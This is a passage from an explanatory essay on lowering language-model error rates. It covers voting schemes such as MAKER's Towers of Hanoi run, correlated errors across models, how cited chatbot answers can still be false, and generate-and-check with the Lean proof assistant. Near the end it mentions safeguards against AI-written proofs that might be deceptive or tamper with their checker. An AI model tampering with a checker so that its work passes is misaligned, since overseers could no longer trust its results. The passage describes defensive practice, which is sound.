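*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* proves that tolerating more errors does not always allow a wider range of output. For one collection of languages, an algorithm can eventually stop making errors while covering a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of tolerated error guarantees a larger share.

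This result, like the paper's result on error rates described earlier, concerns an uncountable collection of languages. Such a collection must include languages that no computer program can recognise, so neither result is a good guide to the languages a chatbot deals with. The positive theorem is also hard to use, because it guarantees that the errors will eventually stop but puts no limit on how long that takes. An observer who has seen no errors for a long time can't tell whether the last one has already occurred.

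## Reducing errors by repeating and voting

Unlike abstention, repetition can lower the error rate without leaving questions unanswered. The system answers the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This uses more computation, and it works only on errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) shows how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail, such as vacuum tubes. The basic idea is to feed the same data into three identical machines and accept the majority result.

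The part that takes the majority can fail too. Let η be the chance that each machine is wrong, and ε the chance that the voting part outputs the opposite of the majority. If all failures are independent, the final output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each copy is wrong 10% of the time (η) and the voting part fails 1% of the time (ε), one round of voting lowers the error to 3.7%. Tripling the whole arrangement and voting again lowers it to 1.4%, but further rounds never get it below 1.03%. No output can be more reliable than the last part that handles it. If the voting part fails one time in six or more, repeated rounds push the error towards the 50% expected from chance.

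Tripling at every step also becomes absurdly expensive. By von Neumann's count, a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts.

Von Neumann's second method avoids the limit set by the last component. It carries each signal on a bundle of lines, and counts the signal as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. Between operations, the machine shuffles the lines and takes majority votes among small groups of them, so that more of the lines agree. If the components fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. A computer with 2,500 tubes, each switching 200,000 times a second, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of the time.

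Larger bundles make vanishing error possible, in the sense used in the first section. The calculation assumes that parts fail independently, although von Neumann called it "a good deal more realistic" to assume that failures depend on each other.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to help a language model solve a very long puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

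Reasoning models from early 2025 failed completely beyond about eight disks when they tried to solve the puzzle on their own, according to Cognizant's account of the project, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). Long runs are hard for models even when each step is easy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy per step falls as a run gets longer, partly because a model makes more mistakes when the text it is reading contains its own earlier mistakes.

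Meyerson and colleagues' system, called MAKER, avoids this by making a fresh call for every move:

1. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. A program discards any reply that is too long (over 750 tokens) or in the wrong format.
4. The system keeps sampling until one answer has k more votes than any other.
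5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

The strategy leaves the model little to work out. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model has to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it has to make the only legal move of another disk.

The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, and set k to 3. Every move therefore took at least three replies, and the whole puzzle took more than 3.1 million. They estimated that this model would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. One was cheaper per token and another made fewer errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini had the best combination of price and error rate. The run finished without an error. This is observed zero, because the replies are random samples and a second run could fail.

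Discarding bad replies mattered, even though they were rare. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but without the filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than chance would explain.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each reply is correct with probability p, and that otherwise it gives one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins by k. It contains k more correct votes than wrong ones. Now swap every vote in it, so that the wrong answer wins by k instead. The original sequence is more probable than the swapped one by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This holds for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning. The correct answer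 therefore wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.99, a single vote has 99 to 1 odds of being correct, and each additional vote in the required lead multiplies those odds by 99.

| Required lead k | Odds of a correct decision at each step, p = 0.99 | Chance of 1,048,575 steps without an error, p = 0.99 | The same, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
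| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 99% | Over 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At p = 0.99, raising the lead by one vote is enough for a run 99 times as long. The lead can be this small because each call covers a single move. A call that covered 1,000 moves would get all of them right only about four times in 100,000, and the whole run would cost more than 10,000 times as much by Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

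In practice, MAKER also avoids von Neumann's problem with the last part, because an ordinary program counts the votes and almost never miscounts.

The formula depends on four conditions:

- *The samples are independent.* The researchers checked this by running 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. No step went wrong both times.
- *At every step, the correct answer is more likely than its strongest rival.* A high average is not enough.
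- *Someone already knows how to divide the task into steps.* Cognizant describes MAKER as executing a known plan. In preliminary tests, the researchers let models divide up long multiplications themselves. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.
- *A program can tell whether two answers are the same.* MAKER requires an exact match.

Step 10,241 came close to breaking the second condition. It took 18 votes, far more than any other step, because some replies read the third peg upside down, mistook its bottom disk for the top one, and proposed an illegal move. The sample replies for the two wrong candidates make the same move but give different resulting positions, so the program counted them as separate answers and split the wrong votes. If it had compared only the moves, it would have added those votes together.

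### When more votes increase the error

If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with one rival answer, requiring a larger lead makes the correct answer less likely to win. By the formula, it wins 40% of the time with one vote, 23% with a required lead of three, 12% with a lead of five and 1.7% with a lead of ten. With a lead of three, one such step in a million would cap MAKER's chance of a faultless run at 23%, and raising the lead to make the other steps safer would lower the cap.

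Voting can help even when only 40% of a model's answers are correct. If the other 60% were spread evenly over six wrong answers, the correct one would be four times as likely as each of them.

On a mixed set of questions, requiring a larger voting lead can first lower the error rate and then raise it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on 90 questions and a 40% chance on 10 others, each with one rival answer. With a single vote, it gets 24% of the questions wrong. Requiring a lead of four votes lowers this to 8.7%, but requiring a lead of ten raises it to 9.8%. As the lead grows further, the error rate approaches 10%, because the system almost always answers the 90 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly. The errors that Tan and colleagues called self-consistent, where all sixteen answers to a question had the same wrong content, are an extreme case of this, and resampling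 would not correct them.

### Programs that failed together

An obvious remedy is to collect votes from different sources, which software engineers tried long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. If the programs fail independently, two of them should very rarely fail on the same input.

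Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

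Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One of the programs failed only 71 times in a million tests, but two programs from the other university also failed on all 71 of those tests. A majority vote among the three would have been no more reliable than the best one alone.

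Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to mistakes that different people make for the same reason. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, possibly because testing catches careless, individual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions.

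The result comes from one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing the work.

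### Errors that language models share

Language models can now write programs cheaply, so people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate overall. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

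*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. The vote probably did worse than the best model both because the models shared errors and because it counted a weak model's answer as much as the best model's.

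*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the errors always coincide. By a standard formula, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

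*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three models, including the now old GPT-4o, over 568 questions. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of models still don't determine how well a group can do. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this and proposes a more direct measure, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Voting, like any other method that picks one of the models' answers, must get those questions wrong too. In this invented example, three models answer yes-or-no questions, and each row represents a quarter of the questions.

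| Quarter | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three | None |
| Second | Only the first | The first and second |
| Third | Only the second | The first and third |
| Fourth | Only the third | The second and third |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, so the pairwise correlations between their errors are identical. But a majority vote is right on 75% of the questions in group A and only 25% in group B. A perfect method for choosing which model to trust would be right on 75% in group A and 100% in group B.

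Chen measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same question. This happened on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations between models predicted. The rate was 12.7% on graduate-level science questions without answer options. Some of these failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, since a wrong key makes every model appear to fail.

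Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge whether fixed claims were true. If the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of the false claims. Suppose that each model accepts 20% of them and the correlation is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each model's own error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

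The researchers measured the same weak effect when they paired models from different families. With classifiers that read each model's internal activity, this pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. When the researchers used the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

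Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked two models about each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the method misses the error.

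### Networks of agents

Many systems now use several AI agents, some proposing parts of a solution and others checking them. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) analyse such systems with the mathematics of error-correcting codes. They divide a task into linked true-or-false claims, such as that a particular step of a proof is valid. Some agents judge single claims, and others check whether small groups of claims are all correct.

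In their example, a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even has an error in the third step. Suppose the agent responsible for that step gives no verdict, but other agents have confirmed the first two steps and a check on the first three fails. The error must then be in the third step. Conclusions like this spread through the network and can settle further claims.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove a formula for the share of claims that remain unsettled in large random networks, and show that recovery has a threshold. They identify small groups of claims that can stay unsettled no matter how long the agents exchange messages, and prove that more cross-checks can remove these groups. They also prove that, in the limit of large networks, the agents' rule does at least as well as any other rule that uses only local information and never draws a false conclusion.

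The theory allows for agents that fail to answer and messages that get lost, but it assumes that every verdict that arrives is correct. If an agent in the example wrongly confirmed the third step, and another agent had confirmed the first, the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that the second step is wrong. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that confident errors and correlated failures are outside the theory. The theorems therefore concern coverage, meaning how many claims a network can settle if its agents never state a falsehood. They do not show how to keep agents from stating one.

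### From a puzzle to questions of fact

MAKER's prompts contain everything the model needs to find the next move, so most of its errors are slips that are unlikely to recur on another attempt. The same is true of some factual tasks, such as copying dates from a supplied document. The model may occasionally misread a date, but voting should catch most such errors if the document is correct and no passage in it is consistently misleading.

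When a model recalls facts, however, the result of voting approaches the model's most probable answer as the number of votes grows. A model that ranks Sydney above Canberra as Australia's capital will almost always get that question wrong after many votes. Voting removes the errors due to sampling, but its error rate on a set of questions can't fall to zero if the model ranks a falsehood first on some of them. For most factual questions, nobody knows in advance whether the model does this.

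Smaller steps don't solve this problem either. Although dividing the Towers of Hanoi into single moves makes each one easy, an obscure birthday is just as hard to recall on its own as in a full biography. Dividing the biography into single claims only makes them easier to compare.

Comparing the answers is also harder. Two correct biographies will rarely match word for word, so something has to decide whether they agree. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this. That would bring back von Neumann's problem, because the voting system would then depend on a part that makes mistakes.

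A system can abstain when a vote has no clear winner, as in the consistency check described earlier. MAKER's rule doesn't allow this and keeps sampling until one answer leads by three votes, even if the model's answers are pure guesses.

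## Why a verifiable answer can still be inaccurate

Unlike asking a model the same question again, searching the web can give it new information. Many chatbots now search before they answer and link to the pages they found. Readers can use the links to check an answer, but a false answer can have links too.

### Accuracy and verifiability

A statement is accurate if it is true, and verifiable if someone can check it with the available evidence, even if the check shows it is false. The table gives an invented example of each combination, in which a chatbot answers a visitor's questions about a museum.

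| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The reader can check it | "The museum opened in 1932", with a link to a public page that gives this date | "The museum opened in 1923", with a link to the same page |
| The reader can't check it | "The museum had 412 visitors yesterday", from an internal record | "The museum had 421 visitors yesterday", from the same record with two digits swapped |

Verifiability depends on the reader, since a museum employee could open the internal record and correct the last answer.

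A visitor who follows the link will discover that the museum didn't open in 1923. Until then, they are as misinformed about the date as about the figure of 421 visitors.

Checking a claim against its linked source doesn't reveal errors in the source itself. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, each with a link, and ten are false. Six of them misreport their sources, and four accurately repeat a source that is wrong. Someone who compares every claim with its source will find and delete the six, but 4 of the remaining 94 claims will still be false. Finding those takes a second source or some knowledge of the subject.

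A program that only copied sentences from a fixed library would never make an unsupported claim, whatever the question. It would still make factual errors, because it would repeat any mistakes in the sentences it copied.

### How a cited answer can go wrong

The usual way to give a model sources is retrieval-augmented generation. A program cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the program finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. Chatbots that search the web use a search engine to find the passages. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, retrieval can improve medical answers, but the answers may still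 contain false statements.

Errors can enter at several points, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, has examples of most of them. Journalists from 22 broadcasters examined answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the study.

If a search finds nothing relevant, a careful system would say so, but Perplexity treated a lack of results as a denial. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and wrote that, according to the broadcaster, he had not, although the broadcaster had made no such claim.

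A source that the search finds may be false or out of date. In 2025, Copilot answered a question about bird flu by saying that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity also took claims from satirical pieces without mentioning that they were satire.

A model can also misread a good source. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to some goods "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited presents the tariffs as a punishment for the two countries' failure to stop fentanyl trafficking. The claim was false and the source didn't support it, so a reader who opened the link could have caught the error.

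Sometimes the cited source doesn't contain the claim at all. The claim is then unsupported, but it may still be true. In one answer, ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, many of which appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. The Swiss journalist who checked the answer found it nearly impossible to tell whether the figures were right.

Finally, a system can write its answer first and look for sources afterwards. The sources it finds may only cover the same general topic. Outsiders usually can't see whether a chatbot worked in this order, but some of its links make it plausible. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico. The answer referred to three of them, and the others included articles on Dutch power plants and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle use the term "ceremonial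 citations" for references that make an answer look thoroughly researched but don't support its claims.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support an answer. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. If two citations each support part of a statement and together support all of it, both count as supporting it, unless another citation supports the whole statement alone.

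Here is an invented answer with four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence | Its citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1932 and has 40 rooms. | One page gives the date, another the number of rooms | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It closes on Mondays. | One page says so, another is about a different museum | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Entry is free. | One page, which doesn't mention prices | No | 0 of 1 |
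| It owns the city's oldest clock. | None | No | None |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the museum now closes on Tuesdays and the page about its opening days is out of date, the answer contains a falsehood but neither figure changes. Liu and colleagues state this limit themselves. (They use "verifiability" for high scores on both measures, which is closer to what is called support here.)

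Citation recall and precision are both necessary. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but almost no precision. An answer with one well-sourced sentence and twenty unsourced ones would have a precision of 100% and a recall of about 5%.

Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four generative search engines, and 34 paid annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall fell to 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, probably because no web page answers such questions directly.

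Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but the annotators found its answers the least useful. It often copied sentences from web pages, which guarantees that the source supports the sentence but not that the sentence is relevant to the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. Precision and usefulness had a strong negative correlation across the four engines, though four are too few to establish a general rule. These results describe the engines in early 2023 and are now only of historical interest.

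### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automatically checks whether sources support medical statements. The researchers used it to test seven models on 800 questions, which yielded 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers, and some contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

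Unless most answers were very short, these two figures suggest that unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's answers were.

An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that models without web access produced valid web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search didn't invent addresses, but nearly half of its answers still contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. SourceCheckup agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, so all these rates are approximate.

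These rates also measure how often statements lack support, not how often they are false. A doctor might recognise many of the unsupported statements as true. The HalluHard rates described earlier have the same limitation, even those for models with web search.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test that focused on accuracy instead. In February 2025, researchers asked five popular chatbots about health topics and judged half of the answers at least somewhat problematic. They chose topics on which misinformation is common, so the rate for everyday health questions was probably lower.

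### News answers

In the EBU and BBC study, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the four chatbots the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions were in 14 languages and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant problems with sourcing in 31% and with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, in 20%.

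*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), an EBU press release, counts an answer as misrepresenting news if it has a significant problem of any kind, including missing links or missing context. By that measure, 45% of answers misrepresented news, but fewer than half of those had a significant problem with accuracy.

The results for individual chatbots show that sourcing and accuracy can differ widely. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. But all four had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers. At least half of Gemini's answers must therefore have had significant sourcing problems but no significant accuracy problem. A reader who judged the chatbots by their links would have wrongly expected Gemini to be much less accurate than the others.

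In 54% of its answers, Gemini attributed information to a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check, often by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suggest that some of these problems may have come from the prompts, which asked each chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In the BBC's own data, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity all improved on sourcing, and by the second round only 10% to 15% of their answers had significant sourcing problems, but ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. The two rounds used different questions and product versions, so the results are weak evidence about any one chatbot, but they are an example of better sourcing without better accuracy.

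The journalists who rated the answers work for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and deciding what counts as a "significant" problem takes judgement. But some errors are beyond dispute. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

### False claims already in circulation

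Retrieval is most vulnerable when a false claim has spread online and no one has yet published a correction. The charity Full Fact studied this period in its August 2026 analysis. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, shortly before publishing their own article and again afterwards.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Most concerned pictures or videos. A single entry can cover several chatbots, and Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

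The models' answers before and after each fact check was published are more informative than the total. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real, but all of those corrected themselves once the fact check was online. After another fact check, Grok stopped accepting a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission, but two Gemini models still called it real. Grok also withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. A correct source on the web helps, but a chatbot may not find it or use it properly.

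One Gemini model generated the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to articles as evidence. These were fake news articles of a kind that Full Fact often debunks, so a reader who checked the links would have found the claim apparently confirmed.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their models through a channel for developers, which differs from what most people use. Google added that some of the models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The objection is fair regarding how often errors occur. But Google tested the website after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact checks were probably already online, so the test can't show how Gemini would have answered before they appeared.

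Web search can also raise the error rate by making chatbots decline fewer questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. NewsGuard, quoted by the EBU and BBC, reports that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. Euronews (2025) reports that none of Perplexity's answers contained false claims in the 2024 audit, but 46% did in August 2025. The average for all chatbots in the 2025 audit was 35%.

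The latest results are better. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, and the chatbots repeated the claims just over 28% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard researchers based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The tests used different questions, so they don't measure a trend precisely. Some of the stories in the NPR test were also several months old, so journalists had had time to publish corrections.

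Avoiding unreliable websites would stop only some of these errors. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a study in which nearly 99% of the sources chatbots cited had a NewsGuard rating of "Generally Credible". The chatbots still struggled to judge claims that PolitiFact had already fact-checked, though giving them curated evidence helped.

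### Links that nobody opens

A link can make an answer more convincing even to people who never open it. A survey covered in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) found that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands those answers cite. Yet *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

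A citation is risky when a chatbot attributes a claim to a respected outlet that never published it. For example, Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, a German news programme, describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited doesn't contain that description. A reader who trusts Tagesschau and doesn't open the link will give the claim more credit because of the programme's name.

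People who check sources may check only part of what matters. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors said that checking the reliability and methods of a model's references gave them a sense of security. This can catch a bad source, but it won't reveal that a good source lacks the claim unless the doctor also reads the relevant passage. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information, warns that invented or misattributed references can give an answer false legitimacy.

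Most of this evidence is what people say about their own habits. To find out whether links make people believe false answers, researchers would have to show people the same false answer, with links for some and without links for others.

### Whether verifiability is the better goal

The main argument for aiming at verifiability is that a model can't establish the truth by examining itself. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood may be as confident of it as of any fact. Karpowicz argues that truth lies outside the model and that in the worst case no internal signal can certify it. It is easier to certify that evidence supports an answer, because the check needs only the answer and the evidence. Karpowicz proves that a program can carry out this check under certain conditions, but stresses that a supported answer can be false and a correct one can lack support.

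Links also let readers judge for themselves, which is valuable when sources disagree. Liu and colleagues make this point, and add that it is hard to decide whether any but the simplest claims are true. When a chatbot relies on a source, correcting the source can correct the answer without retraining, as happened with the picture of the aircraft window.

The argument against relying on verifiability is that it shifts the work of checking to the user. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, distinguishes three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for the user's purpose. A list of links usually helps only with the first, and not always reliably. The user has to answer the other two after already receiving a convenient answer, and may lack the time, expertise, language skills or access to the source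 to do so.

Sometimes a reader can't verify a claim, however hard they try. In its answer about Musk's alleged salute, Gemini attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. The page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*, so a reader without a subscription couldn't trace it any further.

Developers can take over part of this work. A system like SourceCheckup could compare each claim with its source before the user sees the answer, and delete or flag any the source doesn't support. This would make unsupported claims rarer, though a checker whose verdicts differ from doctors' 12% of the time would miss some and reject some supported ones. It would not catch claims that match a faulty source. Copilot's claim about the vaccine trial could pass the check, because the BBC article did report a trial in 2006.

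## Answers that a program can check

A checker that compares a claim with its source has to interpret ordinary language, and sometimes misinterprets it. Other checks need no interpretation. If someone asks a model for two factors of 8,051 and it proposes 81 and 99, a program can multiply them, get 8,019 and reject the answer. If the model then proposes 83 and 97, the program accepts the answer because their product is 8,051.

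In *generate-and-check*, a model proposes an output, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the system releases only accepted outputs. A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates its specification, which is the exact statement of what counts as correct. With a sound checker, no output that violates the specification reaches the user, however unreliable the model is.

### Retries and silence

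An unreliable model slows such a system down but doesn't make it less accurate. If 5% of proposals pass and the attempts are independent, the system needs 1/0.05, or 20, attempts on average. The chance that none of the first 20 passes is 36%. A system that gives up after 100 attempts abstains on 0.6% of such questions. It reaches universal zero relative to its specification if abstentions don't count as errors.

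As with voting, the attempts may not be independent, but this does less harm when a program checks each answer. Suppose the pass rate is 10% on half of the problems and zero on the other half, so the average is still 5%. The system solves each problem in the first half after ten attempts on average and never solves any in the second half. A majority vote could return a wrong answer to every problem in the second half, whereas generate-and-check returns no answer.

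The checker must never accept a wrong answer, because every retry is another chance for a faulty checker to do so. Suppose it accepts all correct proposals but also 1% of wrong ones. If 5% of the model's proposals are correct, 16% of the accepted ones are wrong. On a harder problem, where only one proposal in 1,000 is correct, 91% of the accepted ones are wrong.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a proof is an expression. A small component called the kernel works out what that expression proves and compares the result with the statement the author claims to have proved.

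For example, a whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. To prove that the square of an even number is even, the author has to supply a number whose double is n². Since n² = 4k², that number is 2k². A model that supplied k² instead would have to prove that n² = 2k², which is false unless k is zero, so the kernel would reject the attempt.

The tools used to find a proof do not have to be reliable. Lean users often fill in steps with programs called tactics, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody needs to trust these programs, because the kernel checks the proofs they produce. The same is true of a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses of such models, since an invented step only causes the checker to reject the proof and the model to try again.

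A proof can still look complete when it isn't. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing part and declare new axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems it relies on. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any unfinished part appears in the list as an extra axiom.

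The manual recommends stronger precautions for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, which it classes with deliberately deceptive ones. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. A program called comparator then checks three things:

- The submitted proof is of exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions.
- It uses only the permitted axioms.
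- The kernel accepts it, and in the strictest setting so do several other kernels that different people wrote.

Comparator also runs the submitted code in isolation from the rest of the computer, so that the code can't tamper with the check.

### An exotic four-dimensional sphere

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, and Lean accepted the proof. The conjecture concerns two ways in which spaces can be the same. They are topologically the same if some reversible map between them is continuous in both directions, and smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions, meaning it has no corners or vertical tangents.

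GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between topological and smooth equivalence with the map y = x³ from the number line to itself. The map is continuous in both directions, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero and so isn't smooth there. The two copies of the line are still smoothly equivalent, because the map y = x is smooth in both directions. Under the conjecture, every smooth space that is topologically equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to construct a counterexample, called an exotic sphere, and prove that no map between it and the ordinary sphere is smooth in both directions.

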